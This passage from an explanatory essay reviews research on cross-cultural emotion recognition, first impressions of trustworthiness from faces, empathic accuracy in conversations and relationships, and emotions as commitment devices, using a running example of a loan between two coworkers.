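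A deeper problem is that 95% of the studies in the 2002 meta-analysis used posed faces. The people in the photographs usually felt no particular emotion that viewers could identify correctly or incorrectly. The tests measure whether people share a convention about what fear or disgust looks like. That convention is a poor guide to how people look when they feel an emotion, since posed expressions match it much more closely than felt ones do.

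Even professional actors don't closely follow conventional expressions of emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzes photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were moderately consistent, and viewers judged the same face differently once they had read the scenario. *Context Reconsidered* gives a well-known example, a close-up of Serena Williams's face just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her expression is easy to misread until one sees the full photograph.

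### Small-scale societies

People in different countries might agree about faces because they have seen the same films. So in the 1960s, Ekman went to communities with little outside contact, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea. He and his colleagues told people short stories, asked them to pick the photograph of the matching face, and reported strong agreement with the expected answers. They also filmed nine Fore showing how they would look in such situations. When 34 American students judged the films, they identified happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%. They recognized surprise only 27% of the time and fear 18%, which is about what they would get by guessing among six words.

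This early evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Barrett and colleagues note that until 2008, claims of universal recognition depended largely on three articles about four samples, and that the published accounts conflict. Two reports on the Sadong of Borneo give the same sample size and pattern of errors, but according to one, participants chose from a list, and according to the other, they supplied their own words.

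Later studies found much less agreement. Crivelli and his colleagues showed Ekman's photographs of the Fore to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to name the emotions. The islanders matched his labels no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. They also read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Western participants call fear, as a threat. Maria Gendron and her colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles, which required no emotion words. The Himba put smiling faces together, but didn't separate scowls, frowns and wrinkled noses into the groups that Ekman's theory predicts.

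The Hadza of Tanzania are especially relevant because they live by hunting and gathering, as humans did when these expressions supposedly evolved. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal recognition in two studies. Hadza participants who heard a story and chose between two faces did better than chance only when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, however, found above-chance recognition among the Dioula of Burkina Faso, though it was weak for anger and fear. They had participants choose from a list of words, the method most likely to produce agreement.

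### Millions of videos

Alan Cowen and his colleagues, who think people express far more than six emotions, used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The videos showed settings such as weddings, fireworks and sports, and the links between expressions and settings were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to testing the link between expressions and feelings. It uses 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to film clips, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the experiences the viewers reported.

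Voices give similar results. In *Deep learning reveals what vocal bursts express in different cultures* (2023), Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen and colleagues asked 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate and judge sounds such as sighs, chuckles and shrieks. They found 24 kinds of sound, whose meanings were 79% the same in all five countries. But people don't necessarily recognize every sound they make. Fischer and Sauter cite evidence that different cultural groups sigh with relief, though not all of them hear such a sigh as relief.

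These studies are the best evidence that expressions have common patterns worldwide, and they don't depend on a handful of posed photographs. But the videos from 144 countries show which faces people make at weddings, not what they feel, so Fridlund could accept the result as easily as Ekman. Nearly everyone in these studies also lives in a society with mass media, so the studies can't show how much of the common pattern people learned from one another.

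### Intentions, and the doctrine that other minds are opaque

Anna mostly wants to know what Ben intends. Cultures differ in how much weight they give to that question. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, told 322 people in ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western, about wrongs such as theft and asked how bad they were. Some heard that the person had acted on purpose, others that it was an accident. People in every society gave some weight to intentions or mitigating circumstances, but the amount varied widely, and for some wrongs in some societies intentions made no difference.

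*Cultural and Linguistic Anthropology and the Opacity of Other Minds* (Robbins and Rumsey, 2008) describes a number of Pacific communities, many of them in Melanesia, where people hold that nobody can know what another person thinks or feels. People there probably do still read one another's minds. Rumsey has since argued, from his work in highland New Guinea, that people who profess this doctrine still deceive one another, which they could hardly do without guessing what others believe. The doctrine seems closer to a rule about which guesses people may voice or act on.

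In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) tested how such a rule affects judgments by comparing indigenous Fijians from Yasawa Island, who avoid speculating about others' minds, with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. Unlike the other groups, the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers first prompted them to think about thoughts, the Yasawans judged the failed attempts more harshly. So they could reason about intentions, but usually gave more weight to what had happened. People who judge this way would hold an unpaid debt against Ben even if he had meant to repay it, and would have less need to read his intentions.

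### What travels between cultures

People can usually tell whether an expression is pleasant or unpleasant, even when they don't share a culture with the person making it. Trobriand, Himba and Hadza observers could all do this, at least with posed faces. Finer distinctions seem to depend on outside contact. Hadza who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected face for a story more consistently than other Hadza. Of 27 Hadza with minimal outside contact, only 12 reliably matched the gasping face to the story about fear. A foreigner's smile or grimace is therefore some guide to whether things are going well, but inferring fear or an intention to attack from the face alone would be rash.

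The evidence on lies is less consistent. In *Lie detection across cultures* (1990), Charles Bond and colleagues had Americans and Jordanians judge films of people from both countries lying and telling the truth. The judges could detect lies by their compatriots but not by people from the other country. Bond and Adnan Atoum repeated the exercise with Americans, Jordanians and Indians in *International Deception* (2000). This time people could detect foreigners' lies, even without a common language, and those who couldn't read did so as well as students. But people barely beat chance even with their compatriots, so their accuracy can't fall much when they judge foreigners.

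People across cultures share beliefs about lying much more than they share the ability to detect it. Bond led a team that asked people in 75 countries, in 43 languages, how they can tell when someone is lying. The most common answer worldwide was that liars look away, although eye contact is almost useless as a cue. A nervous borrower who avoids Anna's eyes would arouse suspicion nearly anywhere, even if he were telling the truth about his car breaking down.

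## Judging trustworthiness from faces

People quickly judge strangers' characters from their faces. Anna probably formed a view of Ben's honesty on his first day in the office, before he had told her anything. *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) cites work by Willis and Todorov (2006), among others, in which people formed consistent impressions of faces that they saw for a tenth of a second or less. That consistency doesn't show that the impressions were correct. Siddique and colleagues, who study how children acquire these impressions, cite an experiment in which adults judged trustworthiness after 33 milliseconds.

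Individual judges agree less about how trustworthy a face looks than the usual statistics suggest. Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, had 50 students rate the faces of 46 others. They reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, so the average ratings of another 50 students would probably be almost the same. But the ratings of two students correlated at only 0.20 on average. If two students had each split the faces into a more and a less trustworthy half, they would have agreed about roughly 56% of the faces, compared with 50% by chance.

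Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of agreement among judges, rises with the number of judges, so a large enough panel can score high even when its members agree only weakly. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) make this point in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, where they analyze about 700,000 ratings of some 3,000 faces. They found that who is judging affects judgments of character more than judgments of youth and attractiveness. Some people look more honest than others to most observers, but a good part of an observer's impression of someone's honesty depends on the observer.

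### Where the impressions come from

One source of these judgments is a face's resemblance to an emotional expression. A face whose resting shape looks slightly happy tends to strike people as trustworthy, and one that looks slightly angry as untrustworthy. Someone with naturally low brows can seem unfriendly without feeling anything. *Do I trust you when you smile?* (Galinsky, Erol and colleagues, 2020) notes that ratings of happiness and trustworthiness correlate highly across faces. On this account, people used to reading expressions also see them in bone structure.

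Some psychologists think at least a few of these associations evolved. Mistaking a harmless stranger for a dangerous one usually does less harm than the reverse, so a tendency to see danger in certain faces might have been useful even if it was inaccurate. Over and Cook argue that people learn the associations instead. If faces reveal little about character, experience should teach different people different associations. Over and Cook think people still agree because children learn from fiction, where looks predict character much better than in life. Film villains, for example, are often bald or disfigured.

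There is some good evidence that learned impressions can be fast. People judge a person in glasses to be more intelligent, even after a 100-millisecond glimpse or when told to ignore the glasses, and that response can't have evolved. Across 12 societies, people in more urban ones linked masculine faces with aggression more strongly, and urbanization accounted for about 90% of the variation. That fits the theory that people learn these impressions from sources such as cartoons, though urban societies differ from rural ones in many other ways.

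Seven-month-olds prefer to look at computer-generated faces that adults find trustworthy, which is the best evidence that people don't just learn these judgments from films and other culture. But other researchers found that adults also rated the trustworthy faces as happier and the untrustworthy ones as angrier, so the babies may just have preferred happy-looking faces.

Over and Cook think this problem runs through the whole field. A photograph shows both stable appearance, such as the distance between the eyes, and momentary behavior, such as a smile or a tilt of the head. Researchers have often treated judgments based on either as the same thing. But distrusting someone for a scowl is an inference from something they did, unlike distrusting them for the shape of their jaw. Because of this confound, the baby studies can't show that first impressions are innate, though it doesn't follow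 that they are learned. The confound also affects what accuracy would mean. If Ben looks honest in one photograph because he was half smiling, Anna has learned something uncertain about that moment and perhaps nothing about his character.

### Two estimates of accuracy

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. Studies in the first typically averaged many judges' ratings of each face and checked whether the people who looked more trustworthy behaved better. The correlation was 0.14. The second tested whether judges did better than they would by guessing, with a result of *r* = 0.27.

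Individual judges appear twice as accurate as the averaged ratings, probably because the two figures are in different units. A real advantage of that size would be odd, since averaging cancels out personal quirks. For that reason, Collova, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *Adults' facial impressions of children's niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy*, call accuracy at the level of the single rater the stricter test. Effect sizes for judges are usually in the same units that inflated Bond and DePaulo's *d* for lie detection, so a tiny edge counts as a large effect if every judge has it.

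The measures can diverge widely, as in Rule and colleagues' results for extraversion, which people can judge from faces to some extent. The averaged ratings correlated at 0.30 with how extraverted the students said they were, while a typical single judge's ratings correlated at about 0.16. But the judges' correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the average judge was more than one standard deviation above chance, which most psychologists would call a very large effect.

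The 0.14 correlation overstates Anna's accuracy because she is only one judge. If it comes from panels of 50 who agree as weakly as Rule's students did, the correlation for a single judge would be 0.14 × √(0.20 / 0.92), or roughly 0.065. If Anna split her 200 borrowers into two equal groups by how trustworthy their faces looked, about 53 of the 100 she trusted more would repay, compared with 47 of the other 100.

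Foo and colleagues also found that people judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality or returning money, the last of which is the subject of Anna's question. They conclude that accuracy this modest is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

### Cheating students and trust games

Single studies give mixed results, and two of the most careful found no link between how trustworthy people look and how they behave. Rule and colleagues photographed 46 students with neutral expressions, telling them the pictures were for another experiment. After about 40 minutes of dull tasks, each student was left alone with a kitchen timer and had five minutes to answer questions from a graduate admissions test, with $100 promised to whoever got the most right. An experimenter watching through a one-way mirror saw 26 of the 46 cheat by working after the bell. Students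 at another university then rated the photographs for trustworthiness. Their ratings had essentially no relation to who had cheated (*r* = 0.06) or for how long.

*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) used a trust game with real money. First, 31 people played as receivers. Each player started with 12 Swiss francs, and the receivers decided how much they would return if a sender gave them 10 francs, which the experimenters would triple to 30. On average they returned 6.78 francs, and nine never returned anything. Then 131 new participants, playing as senders, saw a photograph of each receiver and chose whether to send the 10 francs.

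The senders relied heavily on receivers' faces. Among the 56 who saw unaltered photographs, a face rated one standard deviation more trustworthy had 2.37 times the odds of getting the money. The others saw faces that the researchers had subtly reshaped, and the more trustworthy-looking version of a face had 2.7 times the odds of the less trustworthy-looking one. But a receiver's record made almost no difference to whether senders trusted them (an odds ratio of 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.23). Over 31 rounds, senders who saw the unaltered faces earned 257 francs on average. Sending money at random would have earned them 260, and never sending any would have earned 310.

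However, when senders explicitly rated the faces after the game, they gave slightly higher ratings to the more trustworthy receivers. Jaeger and colleagues did not find this again when they paid 266 other people to predict what each receiver would return, whether or not the photographs showed hair and clothing. Confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

Earlier games had produced more encouraging results. Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2013 that people sent more money to receivers who had in fact reciprocated, and studies of this kind put accuracy at about 55%. But people succeeded under different conditions in different studies. Bonnefon's participants read women better than men, and succeeded only when the researchers had cropped out hair and other features. In another 2013 study, by Tognetti and colleagues, people could read men but not women, and the pictures were uncropped.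 Efferson and Vogt, also in 2013, found no accuracy. Several later studies that did find accuracy reused Bonnefon's photographs, and some used only the faces that people had judged most accurately before.

Some positive results also come from comparing different kinds of photographs. One study found that people rated men on America's Most Wanted list as less trustworthy than winners of honors such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues compared peace laureates with minor celebrities who had been arrested. On a seven-point scale, the laureates scored 4.23 and the celebrities' mug shots 3.13. When the researchers replaced the mug shots with press photographs of the same men, the celebrities scored 4.02 and the laureates 3.96. Raters also could not distinguish 15 executives convicted of fraud from 15 of their peers, or 25 soldiers convicted of war crimes from 25 who had received the Purple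 Heart.

Still, neither of these failures contradicts Foo and colleagues' estimate. Jaeger and colleagues analyzed 1,736 decisions about the unaltered photographs, but those decisions concerned only 31 faces, and detecting a correlation of 0.14 between looks and behavior would take about 400 faces. Rule's results from 46 students are compatible with any correlation from about −0.23 to 0.34. Both studies do make a strong link unlikely, and in Jaeger's, people with money at stake got no benefit from seeing faces.

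### Why there might be a weak link

Faces might carry some sign of character. Stirrat and Perrett found in 2010 that men with wider faces were more likely to exploit other players' trust in a game, and that new judges trusted those men less. But in a 2017 study of 137,136 people, Kosinski found no meaningful association between the ratio of facial width to height and the personalities people reported. Efferson and Vogt argue more generally that if some feature reliably marked people as trustworthy, anyone who had it and cheated anyway would do very well, and over time the feature would become a much less reliable sign.

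A second possibility is that people come to behave as their faces lead others to expect. In *Internalized Impressions*, Slepian and Ames (2016) tested this on 90 MBA students. Two days before the experiment, they photographed the students with neutral expressions, and online judges rated the pictures. The students then played a game in which each met ten others. In each pair, both players drew a card marked "high" or "low", decided privately whether to lie about it, and spent two or three minutes trying to persuade the other to believe them. Players who were believed earned 10 points if they had told the truth and 20 if they had lied. Players also earned 10 points for trusting an honest player and lost 20 for trusting a liar.

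Students whose faces looked more trustworthy told the truth more often (*r* = 0.22), by about 12 percentage points for each additional point on the seven-point rating scale. They also expected more people to trust them (*r* = 0.26), and students who expected trust planned to be more honest. Slepian and Ames infer that people with honest-looking faces are treated as honest throughout their lives and come to act that way.

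This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 900 choices came from only 90 people in one course, many of whom knew each other, and the link between face and behavior was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). The students might also expect others to trust them because they know they are honest. Over and Cook point out that the effect could be reversed for some people, since a man with a baby face may learn that he can get away with things. If Slepian and Ames are right, though, Anna can learn a little from Ben's face about how other people have treated him, and that signal would disappear if they stopped judging him by his face.

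### How much weight the judgments carry

People act on these impressions as if they were much more accurate than they are. Over and Cook describe an experiment in which participants needed less evidence to convict a defendant who looked untrustworthy. They also cite Duarte and colleagues, who found in 2012 that borrowers with trustworthy-looking photographs on a peer-to-peer lending site were more likely to get loans. Sutherland and Young (2022) report that facial trustworthiness also predicts consumers' choices. An online lender would judge Ben's picture much as Jaeger's senders judged the pictures they saw.

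Looking untrustworthy may even make a death sentence more likely. *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015) used photographs of 742 men convicted of murder in Florida, half of them on death row and half serving life. According to Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty*, each half had 226 white men and 145 Black men, so that raters' racial bias could not explain a difference between the groups. People who knew nothing about the cases rated the men on death row as less trustworthy. The same was true of men who had been sentenced to death and later exonerated, so the pattern can't be explained only by worse criminals looking less trustworthy.

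Wilson and Rule later found the pattern again with new photographs. But in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, Kramer and Gardner (2019) found little support for it in three attempts, first with the original photographs, then with several images of each man, and then with a larger sample. How trustworthy a man looked clearly depended on which picture of him they used.

The photographs are also a weak point. Boise State Public Radio (2015) reported that the men's expressions ranged from scowls to toothy grins and that their prison uniforms were visible. Jurors would have seen them in different clothes, over days or weeks. A man might also scowl in a prison photograph because of the sentence he has just received. This is Over and Cook's confound again, and it makes the claim about real courts doubtful. The evidence that people punish untrustworthy faces in hypothetical cases is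 firmer.

It is also unclear how long a face keeps influencing people's judgements once they talk, which is a separate question from how accurate those judgements are. In *Do Social Judgements Made From Facial Photographs Predict Those Made In-Person?*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had nearly 700 students rate each other after three-minute speed dates, and had other people rate their photographs. The photograph ratings predicted who would seem attractive or athletic in person, but they explained at most 3% of the variation in traits such as intelligence and confidence, and had no significant link with who seemed kind. The study did not ask about trustworthiness, and in Slepian and Ames's game the photograph ratings did predict whom players trusted after talking face to face.

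Training might help people ignore faces. In *Reducing facial stereotype bias in consequential social judgments* (2023), Hong and colleagues reduced or eliminated the effect of looks on people's sentencing decisions by showing them faces paired with information that contradicted the stereotype. Other attempts have failed. Over and Cook suggest one reason is that people often unlearn an association only in the setting where they were trained.

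## How well strangers, friends and partners read each other's thoughts

People in conversation have much more to go on than people looking at a photograph. While Ben explains about his car, Anna hears his words and tone of voice and forms some idea of what he is thinking. The psychologist William Ickes found a way to check such ideas. He had spent about ten years filming strangers as they met and measuring how much they smiled or how close together they sat, but he came to realize that this left out everything they were thinking (interview in Bye, 2011).

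### From a filmed conversation to a score

Ickes and his colleagues film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone, pauses it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches it again, stopping at the moments the other person marked, and guesses what the other was thinking or feeling. Independent raters compare each guess with the other person's report. A guess gets 0 points if its content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. The result, which Ickes calls empathic accuracy, is the points earned as a percentage of the points available.

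Suppose Ben writes that while Anna was glancing at her phone, he thought, "She must be wondering why I have no savings." If Anna guesses that he was looking forward to lunch, she gets 0 points. If she guesses that he felt awkward about asking, she might get 1, and if she guesses that he was afraid of seeming bad with money, she might get 2. If Ben marked 20 moments and Anna earned 9 of the 40 possible points, she would score 22.5%. She could get that score by being roughly right nine times without an exact match, so it doesn't mean she read 22.5% of his thoughts.

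Strangers score about 22% on average, as Hinnekens, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2015) report in *Weet ik wat jij denkt en voelt*, a Dutch-language review that Ickes co-wrote. The best readers reach about 55%, and chance is about 5%. Researchers can estimate chance by shuffling a judge's guesses so that each is paired with the wrong moment, then scoring them again. Some guesses still earn points because a person's thoughts during one conversation tend to be about similar things. These figures aren't comparable with the 54% for lie detection, because a judge of lies picks one of two answers, while Anna has to come up with Ben's thought herself.

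The scores depend on what people report about themselves. Someone might leave out an embarrassing thought, or work out afterwards what they must have been thinking. Another weakness of live conversations is that each person usually reads only one partner, so it isn't clear how far the score would carry over to someone else (Blanke and Riediger, 2019, *Reading Thoughts and Feelings in Other People*). Some researchers therefore show everyone the same videos of strangers, which makes judges easier to compare but doesn't let them respond to the person they are reading.

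### Words, voices and readable people

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used the video version to find out what judges rely on. They filmed pairs of students arguing about which recent films had been most influential, then gave other students clips of about 28 seconds in one of four forms. These are the scores of the judges who had to infer both thoughts and feelings:

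| What the judges received | Points out of 32 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | 28% |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28% |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 19% |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | 13% |
| Shuffled answers (chance) | 1.89 | 6% |

Judges who could hear the speaker did better than those who only read the words, and seeing the speaker as well added almost nothing, which fits the weak results for faces. Words seem to help most, although judges with only a transcript and judges with only silent video differed so little that the gap could be due to chance. The method may also favor words somewhat, because speakers write down their thoughts while listening to a recording of themselves, and their own words may shape what they remember thinking.

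How well someone scores depends more on the person they are reading than on their own skill. In Hancock and Ickes (1996), *Empathic Accuracy*, nearly half of the variation in scores came from differences in how readable people were. This resembles Levine's idea that a few people give themselves away when they lie while most don't. Researchers have had much less success finding traits that make someone good at reading others. Results for intelligence and self-reported empathy are mixed, and Ickes and Schmid Mast, in an encyclopedia entry, find no consistent support for the belief that women are generally better at it than men.

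Effort and practice improve accuracy somewhat. Ickes told Bye that women try harder when reminded that people expect them to be empathic, and that paying men for accuracy brought them level with women. Hinnekens and colleagues describe the wider evidence on payment as mixed. Ickes also said that showing people how their guesses compared with a particular person's real thoughts improved their accuracy about that person by about 10% on average in a single session.

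### Friends and partners

Friends read each other's thoughts better than strangers do, but they still miss most of what the other is thinking. Ickes told Bye that close friends score about 30%, compared with about 20% for strangers, and that married couples score about the same as friends or slightly higher.

Friends' advantage could come from being better at reading each other's tone and expressions, or from knowing the people and events they talk about. Hancock and Ickes separated the two by having a person eavesdrop on a friend's first conversation with a stranger. The eavesdropper read the friend's thoughts no better than the stranger in the conversation or a second stranger who was also listening in. Hancock and Ickes suggest that two people meeting for the first time talk in terms that anyone can follow, so a friend's private knowledge is no help. One null result can't rule out a small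 advantage in reading tone and expressions, but it suggests that friends do better mainly because they share a history that comes up when they talk to each other. An old friend of Ben's would follow a remark about his brother that meant nothing to Anna, but might be no better than she is at interpreting an awkward pause.

The evidence on couples is less clear than Ickes's summary implies. In *Couple Similarity in Empathic Accuracy and Relationship Well-being*, Berlamont, Ceulemans and colleagues filmed couples, together for about 12 years on average, discussing a problem in their relationship. The 155 couples in the first study scored about 21% and the 172 in the second about 17%, no better than the usual figure for strangers. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers stopped the recording at fixed intervals, every 90 seconds in one study and every 37.5 in the other, when people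 may not have had any distinct thought. The second study also used a finer rating scale, which probably lowered its average. People may also be harder to read in an argument.

Hinnekens and colleagues report that partners' accuracy in reading each other's thoughts rises early in a relationship and falls in long ones. Ickes and Schmid Mast find no consistent evidence that longer-married couples read each other better than newlyweds.

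### When accuracy helps a couple

How accurately people read their partners is only weakly related to how satisfied they are with the relationship. *Empathic accuracy and relationship satisfaction* (Sened, Lavidor and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 studies with 2,739 participants and found a correlation of 0.134. At that strength, about 54% of the more accurate half of participants would be in the more satisfied half, compared with 50% if there were no link. The link was stronger for reading negative emotions (0.171) than positive ones (0.068, which could be chance), and stronger in relationships of moderate length. Berlamont and colleagues found no link in either of their studies, though most of their couples were very satisfied, which would make a link harder to detect.

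Reading a partner accurately can sometimes do harm. In *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003) filmed married couples trying to resolve a problem in their marriage. The spouses and trained observers rated how threatening each partner's thoughts were to the relationship. Spouses who read their partner's thoughts more accurately tended to feel less close after the conversation than before it if those thoughts were threatening, and closer if they were harmless. A husband who notices that his wife is tired can offer to cook, but if he notices that she regrets marrying him, there may be nothing he can do right away.

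This is consistent with the finding that satisfied couples read negative emotions better, since most bad moods don't threaten a marriage. It is also hard to know what causes what. Ickes described to Bye a study in which husbands watched videos of women telling a therapist about their marriages. Abusive husbands tended to think that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When the women became distressed, these husbands reported feeling contempt, and they read the women's thoughts much less accurately than other husbands did. In such men, hostility may cause the misreading rather than the other way round.

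Ickes suspects that evolution kept people from becoming perfect mind readers, because someone fully aware of everyone's needs might neglect their own children, but he admits he doesn't know how to test this. The marriage studies more directly support the narrower claim that some thoughts are better left unread, at least for a short time.

### Overrating how much shows

People misjudge both how well they read others and how well others read them. They overestimate how readable they are, a tendency that Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) named the "illusion of transparency". Capraro and Halpern use it to help explain why anonymous players cooperate. According to the popular psychology site You Are Not So Smart (2010), half of the liars in Gilovich and his colleagues' work on lying thought they had been caught, but only a quarter had. Gilovich and his colleagues attribute this to insufficient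 adjustment. Liars start from their own vivid sense of nervousness and make some allowance for the fact that other people can't feel it, but not enough.

The illusion also affects people who want others to read them. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who were hiding their preferences thought they had given away more than they had. Experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how much their partners had understood. If Ben is honest, he could lose the loan through this second mistake, because he may think his sincerity is obvious and not bother to show Anna the garage's quote.

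### Confidence about close others

People usually feel that they can predict someone they know well, but they can overestimate their accuracy. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied dating couples who had been together for about a year and a half on average. One partner answered questionnaires about their self-esteem, abilities, sexual history and enjoyment of 37 activities, such as going to a bar or playing board games, and the other predicted the answers. On the activities, the predicting partners thought they had matched an average of 21.8 of the 37 answers exactly, but they had matched 10.8. Chance would have given them about 5.

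Some of that accuracy came from knowing what people are like in general. Predictions about the activities correlated at 0.57 with the partner's answers and at 0.28 with those of a randomly chosen person of the same sex as the partner. Confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy on three of the four questionnaires, but on the fourth, which measured self-esteem, the two correlated at 0.53.

People who were more involved in a relationship were more confident in their predictions but not consistently more accurate. Swann and Gill also followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers when they moved in together. Over six weeks, the roommates' average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve. Swann and Gill suggest that people grow more confident as they learn more about someone, whether or not the information is relevant. Learning that a partner gives to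 charity and goes to church might make someone surer that the partner has had few lovers, although the facts may be unrelated.

These were predictions of questionnaire answers, which is a different task from reading a passing thought, and an exact match on a rating scale is a strict test. Confidence still misleads people, much as it misleads judges of lies. Ben's oldest friend might vouch for him with great certainty, but Anna shouldn't treat that certainty as evidence.

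### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) found that trying to take another person's perspective did not consistently help people on any of several tests of interpersonal understanding, and if anything slightly lowered accuracy overall. Across 24 experiments, participants had to spot fake smiles and lies, read emotions from faces and postures, or predict a partner's opinions and favorite activities, and the researchers told some of them to take the other person's perspective. Before running the experiments, the researchers asked 336 people whether this would improve scores on such tests, and 68% expected that it would.

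Trying to take another person's perspective made people rely somewhat less on their own opinions when guessing that person's, but what they relied on instead was no better. Couples tend to agree about many things, so a person's own opinion is often a good guess at their partner's. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have guessed more accurately by assuming that their partner agreed with them.

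In a 25th experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with each of 20 opinion statements. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view or asking the partner about half or all of the statements.

| Strategy | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right |
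|---|---|---|
| Their own choice | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about 2.9 right. The gap between the first two rows could be chance, but asking clearly helped. Even people who asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, because they had to turn spoken answers into numbers. But their predictions were close, correlating at 0.81 with the real answers, compared with 0.50 for people who chose their own strategy.

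The last column may matter more in daily life. People who asked about everything got nearly four more answers right than those who chose their own strategy, but thought they had got only about two more right. Those who imagined their partner's day did slightly worse and were, if anything, slightly more confident. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* concludes that asking is the most widely effective way to understand another mind, and that people seem largely unable to notice when they are using a method that works.

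Nobody in the experiment had a reason to mislead their partner about consumer opinions. If Anna asks Ben whether he will pay her back and he answers honestly, she will learn more about his plans than by imagining his day. If she doubts his honesty, she has to judge whether his answer is true, with only slightly better than even odds of being right.

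## Emotions as commitment devices

Even a sincere promise from Ben may not be enough for Anna, because on payday he will still be $500 better off if he keeps the money. If she refuses the loan for that reason, he can't fix his car, so he would do better if he could make himself unable to keep the money.

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this commitment problem in 1960 and saw that people can gain by limiting their own freedom, provided others know they have done it. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his army so the enemy expects no retreat, and a merchant who signs a contract under which the law will punish him if he doesn't repay a loan.

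In the late 1980s, two economists proposed that emotions can do the job of a contract where people rarely write one, such as for a favor between colleagues. Jack Hirshleifer set out the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) and his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Guilt, anger and love make people do things that a cool calculation would reject, but people who have these feelings can still come out ahead because others notice the feelings and behave differently. Frank points out in the 1987 article that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that where trust matters there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher".

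### Guilt, anger and love

Guilt makes promises believable. Suppose keeping Anna's money would make Ben feel so bad that he would pay $600 to be rid of the feeling. Repaying $500 is then the better choice for him, even if Anna could never punish him. But his conscience helps him only if Anna knows about it before she decides whether to lend. If she knows, she lends, Ben fixes his car, and she gets her money back. If she doesn't know, she may refuse, and his conscience gains him nothing, or she may lend anyway, and it costs him the $500 that a man without a conscience would have kept.

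Anger does the same for threats. Suppose Ben doesn't repay, and recovering the $500 in court would cost Anna $600 in fees and lost wages. If she considers only the money, she will write off the debt, and if Ben expects that, he has no reason to pay. If he knows that she loses her temper and would sue anyway, he pays. Anna then never has to sue, so her temper costs her nothing. Ben's guilt costs him $500 every time it works, so he comes out ahead only if the loans and other opportunities it brings him are worth more.

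Anger can also help someone take a larger share without creating any value. Reed and DeScioli describe a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out. If the buyer gives in, the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses.

Love commits people to each other despite later temptation. If Ben's girlfriend thinks he will stay only until someone better comes along, she has little reason to move to another city with him. If he loves her, he is less likely to reconsider every time he meets someone attractive. Reed and DeScioli cite research by Gonzaga and colleagues linking people's smiles, gestures and leaning forward to how much love they felt and how much their partners thought they felt.

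In Frank's account, as summarized by Collins (2012) in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, evolution produced a conscience rather than better foresight because people tend to give too much weight to the present and evolution modifies what is already there. Cheating Anna would bring Ben $500 now and a bad reputation later, and guilt makes him feel some of the later harm immediately. This second use of guilt doesn't depend on anyone seeing it, so guilt-prone people might prosper as long as word of their honesty got around.

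### Why some cheats survive

Frank assumes that honest people show some sign of their honesty, but that reading it takes effort. He doesn't conclude that everyone ends up honest. The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows what follows from his assumptions. Two cooperators get $2 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets $3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.

Suppose a cooperator can pay 50 cents to find out for certain who is honest and pair up with another cooperator. She then makes $1.50. If she doesn't check, she makes $2 when she happens to meet a cooperator and nothing otherwise.

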